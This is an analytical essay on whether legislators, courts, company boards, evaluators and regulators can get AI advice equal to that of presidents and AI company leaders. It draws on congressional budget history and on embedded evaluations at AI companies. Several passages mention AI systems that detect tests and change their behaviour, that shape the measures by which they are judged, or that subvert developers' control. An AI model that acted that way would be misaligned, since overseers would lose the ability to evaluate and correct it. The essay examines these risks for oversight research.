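Much of the argument would not apply to a human ruler with an AI adviser, because courts and voters can still demand reasons from a president and judge them. They can reject "Grok recommended it" as a poor reason. Rost notes that there is no AI equivalent of replacing an official who performs badly, but voters can replace a president, and Congress can remove one. A president must also understand a plan well enough to give orders, and others must understand it well enough to carry them out, which limits how incomprehensible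 useful advice can be.

But Rost's point about measurement does carry over. Legislators can hold a central bank to account without matching its economists, because they can see whether it met its inflation target. Rost warns that a much more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures by which others judge it. A well-advised president might do the same, for instance by choosing policies that look successful until the election and fail afterwards. A committee, a newspaper and the voters could all be wrong, because they would rely on the same figures. Requiring the president to state the expected results in advance and letting somebody else collect the data would help.

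The human ruler might also stop ruling in practice. Rost describes a court that allowed a sentencing algorithm to inform judges but not to decide for them. He thinks this arrangement works while judges can still form their own opinions, but doubts it would survive a very large gap in understanding. If a president approved whatever a model proposed without being able to assess it, the model would hold the power, and the president would be another overseer who understood too little to object. Rost's argument would then apply almost in full.

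Current AI advice is far from that point. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same six conditions to six existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost finds that disclosure works well where the gap is small and secrecy is the only obstacle, as with sentencing algorithms that companies protect as trade secrets. Disclosure loses its effectiveness where an AI system can detect a test and change its behaviour. Rost made the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, because the arrangements with the widest gaps were also among the least well designed. By this standard, Trump's conversation with Grok belongs with the sentencing algorithms, because any member of Congress who had the transcript could understand it.

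## Whether equal access can be guaranteed

Legislatures have been trying to match the executive's expertise for more than 50 years. Setting up an office of experts has been fairly easy, but keeping it funded, supplied with the executive's information and trusted by both parties has been much harder. A law guaranteeing overseers the same AI as the executive would face the same difficulties.

### Earlier attempts

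Until 1974, Congress relied largely on the president's budget office for estimates of what bills would cost, and had no figures of its own to argue with. President Nixon was also refusing to spend money that Congress had granted, a practice called *impoundment*. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act restricted impoundment and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose estimates have since annoyed both parties. In 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, although the White House had promised savings. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured. Neither plan became law, though the estimates were only part of the reason.

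Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board with equal numbers from each party. The office wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, credits it with giving legislators a source of information besides the industry. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office stayed neutral because it had to serve committees led by rival politicians. If he is right, an adviser can become more honest when rivals share it.

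A new Republican majority stopped funding Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which saved about $22 million a year. Moran blames conservative hostility to independent expertise. Some conservatives were hostile, partly because the office had doubted President Reagan's missile defence plan. But the office's reports also often took more than a year, and the majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own budget first.

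Congress could also close the technology office without changing how it passed laws, because no bill had to wait for the office's opinion. By contrast, committees need a CBO estimate for any bill they report that may affect spending or revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). An AI adviser for overseers would probably last longer if some routine procedure depended on it.

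The law that created the technology office still stands, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million in 2019, but the final law left the money out. In 2023 Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive the office, citing AI, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. The bill also failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over some of the office's work.

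Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office was created partly because of a leak. Before it opened in 2012, an opposition party that wanted an official costing of an election promise had to ask government departments, which worked for its opponents. During the 2010 campaign, someone leaked a Treasury analysis of an opposition policy to a newspaper, and the opposition then refused to submit the rest of its policies. Now any member of parliament can ask the office to cost a policy and, outside election campaigns, can keep the request and the answer secret. But the office still gets much of its data from the departments and has to use the government's economic forecasts, so an opposition that thinks those forecasts are too optimistic can't have its policies costed on different ones.

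Britain gives opposition parties money and lets them hire their own advisers. The amount of *Short money*, named after the minister who introduced it in 1975, depends on the seats and votes each party won. Under this arrangement the government cannot influence the advice, but it can try to change the funding. In 2015 a Conservative government proposed a 19 percent cut but dropped it after the other parties protested.

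American presidential candidates have received intelligence briefings since 1952. President Truman, who had taken office in 1945 knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb, offered them to both parties' nominees. No law requires the briefings, so they depend on the sitting president's goodwill. They give candidates facts but no advice on what to do. Even so, Richard Nixon later accused John F. Kennedy of exploiting, during the 1960 campaign, a briefing about secret plans for Cuba. The head of the CIA denied having told Kennedy about the plans. In 2024 Donald Trump said he would decline his briefing because he expected people to accuse him of leaking it.

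### Current proposals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend in their report on AI-enabled coups that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no group has them alone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest speeding up the adoption of AI in Congress and especially in the courts, because they expect AI to favour the executive by default.

They also ask whether engineers could build the executive's AI to serve its overseers directly. It might send committees regular updates, report abuses to Congress, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. This could give overseers some of the executive's private data. A president would object to an adviser that reported to Congress, and courts might side with the president. The idea is more plausible for systems that handle permits or benefits, which Congress pays for and which hold less confidential information.

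Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI used for national security, and wants whistleblowers in that field to be free to talk to Congress. It also wants a plan ready in case the government runs its own frontier project. The plan would divide control of the project, guarantee access for others, require outside audits and set an expiry date. Forethought expects officials to design such a project in a crisis, when they will use whatever plan already exists.

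Asterisk applies the engineering idea of graceful degradation to AI policy. Just as an aircraft should still be able to land when one engine fails, AI policy should still work when the executive is hostile to it. Asterisk therefore calls for technical expertise outside the president's control. Its more ambitious proposal is a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, who would help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the commission's leaders at will, which makes it a poor place for expertise meant to survive a hostile president.

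Courts could also appoint their own AI experts. The Federal Rules of Evidence already let judges appoint expert witnesses, but judges seldom do, because American courts mostly rely on each side to bring its own. A neutral expert would help most when only the government can afford a good expert of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues add that judges' habit of deferring to agencies, which the Supreme Court weakened in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, would be harder to justify if AI gave judges comparable expertise. But judges would still not see whatever an agency had left out of the record.

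### The Library of Congress's request

The Library of Congress runs the Congressional Research Service, which gives legislators nonpartisan analysis. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, asked a House subcommittee for $5.4 million to set up a central AI platform. He warned that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress."

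The Library of Congress wanted a secure place to train and run models on confidential data. One model would work on legislation for its research service, and another would help catalogue the Library's collections. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reports that legislators had introduced more than 14,000 bills since January 2025 and that the research service had 12 people to summarise them.

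Newlen (2026), in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, told senators in May that the Library had already run an experiment in which six language models wrote 3,000 bill summaries. Staff judged fewer than 3 percent of them acceptable. Newer models would probably do better. The research service then planned to use AI for separate steps in the work, but Newlen said the plan would very likely be obsolete if it could not begin in fiscal 2027.

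The platform would at first have done office work such as summarising bills, not given strategic advice. But members would need a secure system like it before they could safely ask how to defeat the president's next move. Senator Mike Rounds asked whether the Library meant to hire a large commercial cloud company to build something members could use themselves. Newlen replied that the Library would be willing to lead work on a platform for all of Congress.

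By early December, Congress had not passed a full-year law that could pay for the platform. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $875.2 million for the Library, $8.2 million less than the Library had requested. The shortfall is larger than the platform's whole cost, but the committee's totals do not show whether it rejected the platform or cut something else. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft on November 12, but a dispute over total spending kept it from voting on any of its bills. A stopgap law was funding Congress's agencies until December 11, but such laws rarely pay for new projects.

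The platform would cost less than 1 percent of the Library's budget. A dispute over the whole federal budget delayed it, though nobody appears to have objected to the platform itself. Such delays are a serious problem for any plan to keep overseers' access to AI equal to the executive's, because AI changes faster than Congress passes budgets.

### Which parts of the gap a law could close

The date of first access is the easiest of the six parts of the advisory gap to equalise. When agencies receive a model early under Executive Order 14409, Congress could limit them to testing it until an office in each chamber and one in the judiciary also had it. Because the agencies want to use the model, this would give them a reason to get Congress connected quickly.

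The law would also need to deal with officials who stall. Asterisk describes a provision in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would let whistleblowers take their cases to federal court if the Labor Department fails to decide them within 180 days. An access law could similarly let a company supply Congress directly once officials missed a deadline.

A law can require equal model quality too, but it has to define "the same model". Inspectors can compare *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from a model's weights. If the executive's copy and Congress's copy have the same hash, their weights are almost certainly identical. But a model's instructions and tools also affect its answers, and inspectors would have to compare those separately. If an agency trains its own model, Congress would have to get it from the executive.

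The law can also equalise what a model refuses to do for executives and for their overseers. If an agency persuades a company to relax a model's limits, the law could entitle Congress to the relaxed version, or at least to a description of it. However, overseers might need different exceptions to those limits, such as permission for the model to criticise politicians by name.

Inference compute mostly costs money. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of producing an excellent plan, and the model can recognise such a plan. A committee that pays for 20 attempts gets an excellent plan 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20), and a president who pays for 200 can do at most 12 percentage points better. If each attempt has only a 1 percent chance, the committee succeeds 18 percent of the time and the president 87 percent. A modest budget is therefore almost as good as a large one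 for ordinary questions but much worse for very hard ones.

Congress could easily afford the modest budget. If each question cost $8, the price of Scott Alexander's AI forecast, each of the 535 members could ask ten questions a day for 250 working days a year, at a total cost of $10.7 million. That is about 0.15 percent of the $7.3 billion that Congress provided for itself and its agencies in fiscal 2026. However, the law could not guarantee equal spending, because nobody outside the executive knows how much computing power it uses per question.

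Congress mostly controls its own staff and tools. It can train its aides, let them use AI agents, and hire technical experts through fellowships such as TechCongress, which Forethought recommends. It could never match the executive's nearly 3 million employees, but it doesn't need that many because it does not run the country.

Private data is by far the hardest part of access to equalize. The Congressional Budget Office has had a legal right to agencies' information since 1974, yet in its testimony for the 2027 budget it still described difficulties getting federal data. Complete equality would also be undesirable. A president who had to share every negotiating position with 535 legislators could not bargain with them or with another government. The opposition would be unlikely to want to share its own plans in return.

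Software that audits the executive's AI without revealing sensitive information may be a partial solution. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether this is possible. An auditing model might run inside an agency's secure network and answer only yes or no. A committee could ask it whether any official had requested advice on keeping transfers below the reporting limit. Agencies would resist unlimited questions, because the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). They might accept a fixed number of questions on agreed subjects.

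### Who may ask

In Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, imagined an AI that could judge policies better than human analysts and devise the best campaign strategies, and asked who in government would be allowed to use it. He left his questions unanswered, but they are a good test of any guarantee of access. As he noted, few of them arise if everyone can use the same service. They matter most for models that are secret, restricted or very expensive.

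Cowen asked whether any member of the House could consult the AI, and what would happen when one party held the presidency and both chambers. If only committee chairs had access, that party would have a near-monopoly on the AI's advice. Australia's rule for its parliamentary budget office is better because every member can use the office, whatever the majority thinks of them.

He also worried that giving every member access would be like putting the whole House on the Intelligence Committee, and that reckless members might pass what they learned to foreign powers. But members can ask a powerful model about public records without seeing any secrets. If the model's own abilities, such as hacking, are dangerous, members could use a version with extra safeguards, as the public did with Fable 5. Classified files could stay with the committees that already receive them.

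A second question was whether the president could veto other people's access. Cowen expected a president to treat the AI as a sort of weapon and claim the right to use it at will. The law would have to rule out a veto expressly, and even then the executive could block access indirectly. For example, its agencies investigate congressional aides who need security clearances, and they could delay those investigations.

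For now, the CBO would be a safer host than the Library of Congress, because congressional leaders appoint the CBO's director and the president has no part in it. The president nominates the librarian of Congress, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, which is why Newlen was only acting librarian. First Branch Forecast's *Leg Branch Bill Advances in Senate* describes unlawful White House efforts to take over several legislative agencies. House appropriators have since added a section on the librarian's appointment to their spending bill.

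Cowen's third group of questions concerned rivals. A service for members of Congress would not help their challengers. Ethics rules forbid members to use official resources for campaigns, so they could not openly ask it how to win re-election, but good advice on a popular budget fight would still help them win. For the presidency, Congress could build on the intelligence briefings for nominees that Truman began and require that each major nominee get the same models as the White House. Unlike the briefings, this access should not depend on the president's consent.

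Somebody would have to decide who counts as a major nominee or an opposition party. Cowen asked, perhaps half-jokingly, whether people could start a small British party just to get access. Short money requires a party to win two seats, or one seat and 150,000 votes, which would discourage most of them. He also asked about coalition partners and Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party whose members refuse to take their seats in London. The Liberal Democrats lost their Short money when they joined a coalition government in 2010. The Democratic Unionists kept theirs when they supported a minority government from 2017, because they had not formally joined it. Sinn Féin could not receive Short money, so in 2006 the House of Commons created a similar allowance for it.

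Parliament could settle these cases one at a time because the sums were small. Cowen feared that access to a powerful AI would raise the stakes of every coalition and make it more fragile. A small party deciding whether to enter government would have to weigh losing its AI adviser, or gaining a much better one, alongside the policies on offer.

### Secret questions and shared suppliers

A committee's questions to an AI model would show the president what the committee suspects and plans to do, and whoever runs the service might be able to see them. This is a strong reason not to let an executive agency provide Congress's AI, however good the agency's models are.

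A private supplier is safer but not completely safe. In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department, looking for the source of leaks to the press, obtained from outside companies communications records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff. The records did not include the content of messages. A law could require the supplier to delete questions at once, or to encrypt them so that only the member could read them. Hackers are also a danger. In November 2025 the CBO confirmed a breach of its network, and officials reportedly feared that the intruders had seen exchanges with congressional offices.

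The drawback of deleting everything is that voters also have an interest in how legislators use AI. A reasonable compromise would keep members' questions secret from the executive and one another, but have an inspector chosen by both parties check for serious misuse.

Overseers who all rely on the same company can also lose access at the same time, as happened when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. If they use the same model, they also share its blind spots. Suppose an auditor, a committee, a newspaper and an opposition party each have a 20 percent chance of noticing the canal transfers. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice 1 − 0.8^4 = 59 percent of the time. If all four use a model that misses the same clue, the figure could be close to 20 percent.

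Overseers might therefore do better with several slightly weaker models than with only the president's model, which is a reason not to interpret parity strictly. Ideally, they would have the president's model, to help them anticipate the advice the president is getting, and at least one model from a different company.

### Majorities that cut off the money

The treatment of GAO shows how a majority friendly to the president can weaken an overseer. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws. The White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over the administration because it belongs to the legislative branch (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

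House appropriators had earlier proposed to cut GAO's funding by half, according to First Branch Forecast. In May 2026 they proposed a 24.6 percent cut, from $811.9 million to $611.9 million. They also wanted to stop GAO from suing over impounded money unless both chambers passed a resolution allowing it. The president's allies could then block such a lawsuit by controlling just one chamber. The Congressional Research Service reports that an amendment to give GAO more money failed by 27 votes to 33, and one to preserve its right to sue failed by 28 to 34.

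The Senate's draft would instead give GAO $860 million, about what it had asked for, and contains no limit on lawsuits. Disagreement between the chambers has protected GAO, even though Republicans controlled both. But the agency has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

An ordinary law can't fully prevent this, because the next majority can repeal it. Germany protects its parliamentary minority by putting the right of inquiry in the constitution, but an American amendment on AI access is very unlikely. A fixed formula like the one used for Short money would at least force a majority to change the rule openly.

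Congress could also give the money to individual members. In the same bill that would have cut GAO, House appropriators reduced most committees' funding by 5.4 percent but raised members' office allowances by 5.9 percent, to $900 million. Each member, including those in the minority, gets about $2 million. Politicians who readily cut a watchdog's budget are more reluctant to cut their own offices' budgets. A frontier model bought from an office allowance would be harder for the majority to take away than one housed in a central agency, though each office would have to manage its own security.

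### How much is enough

Even a well-designed law would leave the executive with better data and more staff, so full parity is not possible. A lower standard would give overseers enough capacity to detect abuses and contest them in time. A simple model shows why this might be sufficient.

Suppose a plan is worth *G* to the president if it succeeds and costs the president *L* if overseers expose and defeat it, which they do with probability *p*. The plan is worth trying only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as

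*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the president would lose three times what the canal is worth when the plan is defeated, overseers can deter it by defeating such plans more than a quarter of the time. If the president would lose only a third of what the canal is worth, they would have to defeat such plans more than three quarters of the time.

AI advice mainly affects *p*. *L* depends on whether voters, judges and the president's own party punish an abuse once they know about it. If critics are right that overseers lack the will to act, *L* is small, and even excellent detection may not deter a president.

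The CBO is a good precedent for the lower standard. It has fewer than 300 staff and less data than the executive, but legislators cite its estimates against presidents of both parties. Its figures only have to be good and independent enough that a president cannot dismiss them, even if the president's budget office produces better ones.

But what counts as enough will change as the executive's models improve. A better adviser will find ways to avoid detection, which lowers *p* unless the overseers improve too. The law could therefore set a maximum delay, for example by requiring that the overseers' best model be no more than a month older than the executive's.

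Detection also suits some overseers better than others. An auditor who finds the four transfers has largely succeeded, even if the ministry has a more capable model. An opposition party negotiating over the budget has nothing to detect, and it is at a disadvantage whenever the other side judges the bargaining better. The party therefore has a stronger claim than the auditor to get the same model on the same day as the other side, which is relatively easy for a law to provide.

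Congress could measure whether its overseers have enough access. A trusted team could use the best available model to hide invented abuses in realistic copies of government accounts, then count how many the committees and auditors find. GAO has experience with this kind of test. In 2014 its investigators applied for subsidised health insurance online and by telephone under 12 invented identities, and 11 of the applications succeeded.

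## Company leaders and those who oversee them

The leaders of an AI company make their own AI adviser, while a president has to get one from someone else. Company leaders can use a model before anyone outside knows it exists, and they decide how much inference compute to spend on a question. They also control the model their overseers would need to match them. Congress could pass a law to get access to the president's model, but company directors and outside evaluators mostly have to ask the company's leaders for access to theirs.

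In other respects, these overseers are in a stronger position than Congress. A chief executive cannot veto the board's decisions or claim executive privilege, and at most companies a majority of directors can quickly dismiss the chief executive.

### What insiders get first

AI companies often have better models than the public does. Forethought gave two examples in 2025. Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 but released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but had not released it four months later. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because the model was so good at hacking, while Anthropic's staff and selected customers used it.

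Outsiders rarely learn when a company's staff began using a model, though METR did for some of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers the date when most employees got access to a model one of the most useful in METR's assessment. A model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

A fixed delay between internal use and public release matters more as progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The length of the tasks models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, so insiders with a three-month lead can give their model tasks about 1.8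 times as long as the public can. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, insiders could give their model tasks 3.2 times as long.

Forethought considers a more extreme case, in which AI does all AI research. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would then produce three years of progress in the first four months, roughly the progress made between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. AI companies have not reached this point. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

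Access to AI can also become unequal inside a company. Employees have been able to use versions of a model with few safety guardrails months before the public got a more restricted one. If employees lose this access, as Forethought expects, the chief executive could keep it, and might insist on using the model without monitoring, arguing that this saves time or reduces legal risk, since a court can demand logs. A chief executive can also direct more computing power to the questions they care about most. OpenAI's o1, an old model, improved from about 20 percent to about 80 percent on a mathematics competition when it could use more computing power to answer.

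### How leaders use AI for strategy

The leaders of AI companies use AI for strategy, at least in mild forms. In August 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published five prompts he used at work. In one, he asked Copilot to infer from his earlier dealings with a person what was likely to be on that person's mind at their next meeting. In another, he asked for a project update and the tough questions it was likely to provoke. In both, he was asking for a forecast of how other people would react. But he was using GPT-5, which was available to anyone.

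No public account shows the leader of an AI company asking an unreleased model how to handle the board or a regulator. Such a conversation would probably leave no trace outside the company, so the lack of public accounts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model early, and three of the seven directors have doubts. An internal model with access to years of minutes and emails could predict which of the three would give way. It could also recommend which objection to answer first in the briefing papers, and suggest holding the vote a week before an outside evaluator reports. The chief executive could follow this advice without lying. The three directors would have only the briefing papers and whatever AI they use at home.

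### Boards

OpenAI's board had trouble getting information long before AI models were this good. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the next board attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

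The directors got some of their information from insiders. Ilya Sutskever, both a director and the company's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

The overseers lost this dispute even though they moved first. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had known too little about Altman and had also misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. A good adviser might have told them to explain their reasons in public, to speak to Microsoft beforehand, or not to remove him.

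The employees decided the outcome because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI did most of the research, a threat to resign would matter less, whichever side the staff took. That might make it easier for a board to remove a chief executive, but it would also make it easier for a chief executive to ignore the staff, even if directors had better advice.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the release of a model. This power comes late if the concern is how leaders use a model before its release.

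At Anthropic, a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a rising share price gives them no reason to go easy on its leaders. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the business. But a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees do not run the company and depend on its staff to tell them what its newest models can do.

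Some boards could do little even with perfect information. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any directors who tried to dismiss him.

Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, gives directors the right to inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A director could argue that this right covers the chief executive's exchanges with an internal model, if the company keeps them. No court appears to have ruled on this, but the director's claim looks stronger than a congressional committee's claim to a president's prompts.

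Directors could also consult a rival company's model. As long as several companies are close to the frontier, an OpenAI director could use Anthropic's best public model, which would be only a few months behind the one available to Altman. However, the company would have good reason to forbid directors from pasting its board papers into a competitor's product. If they use the company's own model instead, its staff may be able to see what they asked, so Sutskever's worry about leaks would apply to every prompt.

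### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the companies have recently given outside evaluators desks in their offices. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which is close to promising them equal information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in the company's offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive under those terms.

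METR's first large assessment shows how much this power over redaction matters. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the team could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered.

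The access still revealed something the public would have missed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's threshold for early warning. A director who had read only the public version would have had no reason to ask about this.

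Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that the company ended the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have covered the computing power used to answer a chief executive's questions, but an outsider who cannot see how a company divides its computing power overall is unlikely to be able to see that much smaller use.

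OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

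Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI had placed on its work, and this right has already proved useful. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4, Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo will be unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, had welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

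*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it evaluates, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The complaint about closeness has some basis. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and one member of the assessment team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company but declined it. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, disclosed the offer, and published a conclusion that the company had softened in its own report.

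The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. An evaluator in that position can oversee the company only as long as the company allows it. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

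### Whether evaluators may use the strongest model

Examining a model is different from getting its help. A team investigating whether a company's leaders are misleading their board would benefit from an AI that can read every internal document, ideally the same AI the leaders use.

METR has tested unreleased models before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time. But Brinsa notes that in the assessment that ended in October, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which it used mostly to analyse data.

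The six people now at Anthropic might be able to use an unreleased model if they have the same tools as the company's own risk teams. They would then be among the few overseers with the same AI as the executives, although Anthropic could take it away and might be able to read what they asked it. OpenAI's assessors have less reason to expect such access because they work within an agreed scope. Neither company has announced that evaluators may use its strongest model for any analysis they like.

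### What regulators may see

Regulators have legal rights that evaluators lack, but these rights mostly concern disasters and released products.

| Law | What the company must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days |
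| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits | Every year, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed the computing threshold for "systemic risk" | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Documents, and access to the model for evaluation | When the European Commission asks, for models that the Act covers |

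California's quarterly summaries come closest to addressing this problem, because they cover models that the company may never release. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A chief executive who used a secret model to outmanoeuvre the board or the regulator would therefore not have to mention it in the summaries.

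The audits in Illinois may go deeper. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first state law to require them. But the first audits are more than a year away, and an auditor checking whether a company followed its safety framework will learn about the leaders' use of AI only if the framework covers it.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, restrict its sale, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. Its preamble says they should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that strategic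 advice to its chief executive falls under this exemption.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using the model internally before release. Apollo is concerned with AI that escapes control, but the timing matters just as much for strategic advice. By the time a model is released, the company's leaders may have had months of help from it and may already be using its successor.

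California's law directly helps one overseer, the board. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report concerns anonymously, and must show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to show it to that person. In 2023 Sutskever lacked such a channel and had to use a disappearing email instead.

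### Sharing the strongest models or restricting them

Companies have serious reasons for withholding their best models and their secrets. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It had an even better reason to restrict Mythos, because anyone with the model could have used it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic gave it to its Project Glasswing partners, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything similar.

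The objection to Glasswing is that a private company chose who could prepare. Anthropic decided which infrastructure was important enough to defend and which organisations it could trust, with no agreed public standard for either. An organisation left off the list could not appeal, and even the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly lacked full access. Anthropic may have chosen well, and releasing Mythos to everyone at once would have been worse. But the same discretion would allow a less scrupulous company to favour its allies. The June restrictions and the executive order have since moved some of that discretion from the company's leaders to the executive branch.

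These reasons justify keeping a model from criminals and competitors, but they are much weaker when applied to the company's own directors, who already have a legal duty to protect its secrets. Letting a dozen directors and trustees use a model that many employees can use adds very little risk.

Forethought recommends that companies restrict AI that can design weapons and give AI that can hack to defenders first. But it wants them to share AI that is good at strategy with the public wherever possible, because such AI is mostly useful and seldom dangerous when many people have it. If a company can't release it, Forethought says that board members, many employees, auditors, regulators and legislators from more than one party should get the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state. They would then have equally capable models, but Forethought adds that equal access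 could fail if a few people controlled most of the inference compute.

Forethought also proposes limits on what executives may do inside the company. Anyone using a model without guardrails, including the chief executive, would have to do so through software that records each request, or get permission from several people first. The company might also decide not to train such models. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals, and no small group of executives could have much stronger AI for research than everyone else. Forethought thinks such limits would work partly because many people seize power only when they get the chance. A leader might consider seizing power only after a model without guardrails identified it as the best way to reach the leader's other goals.

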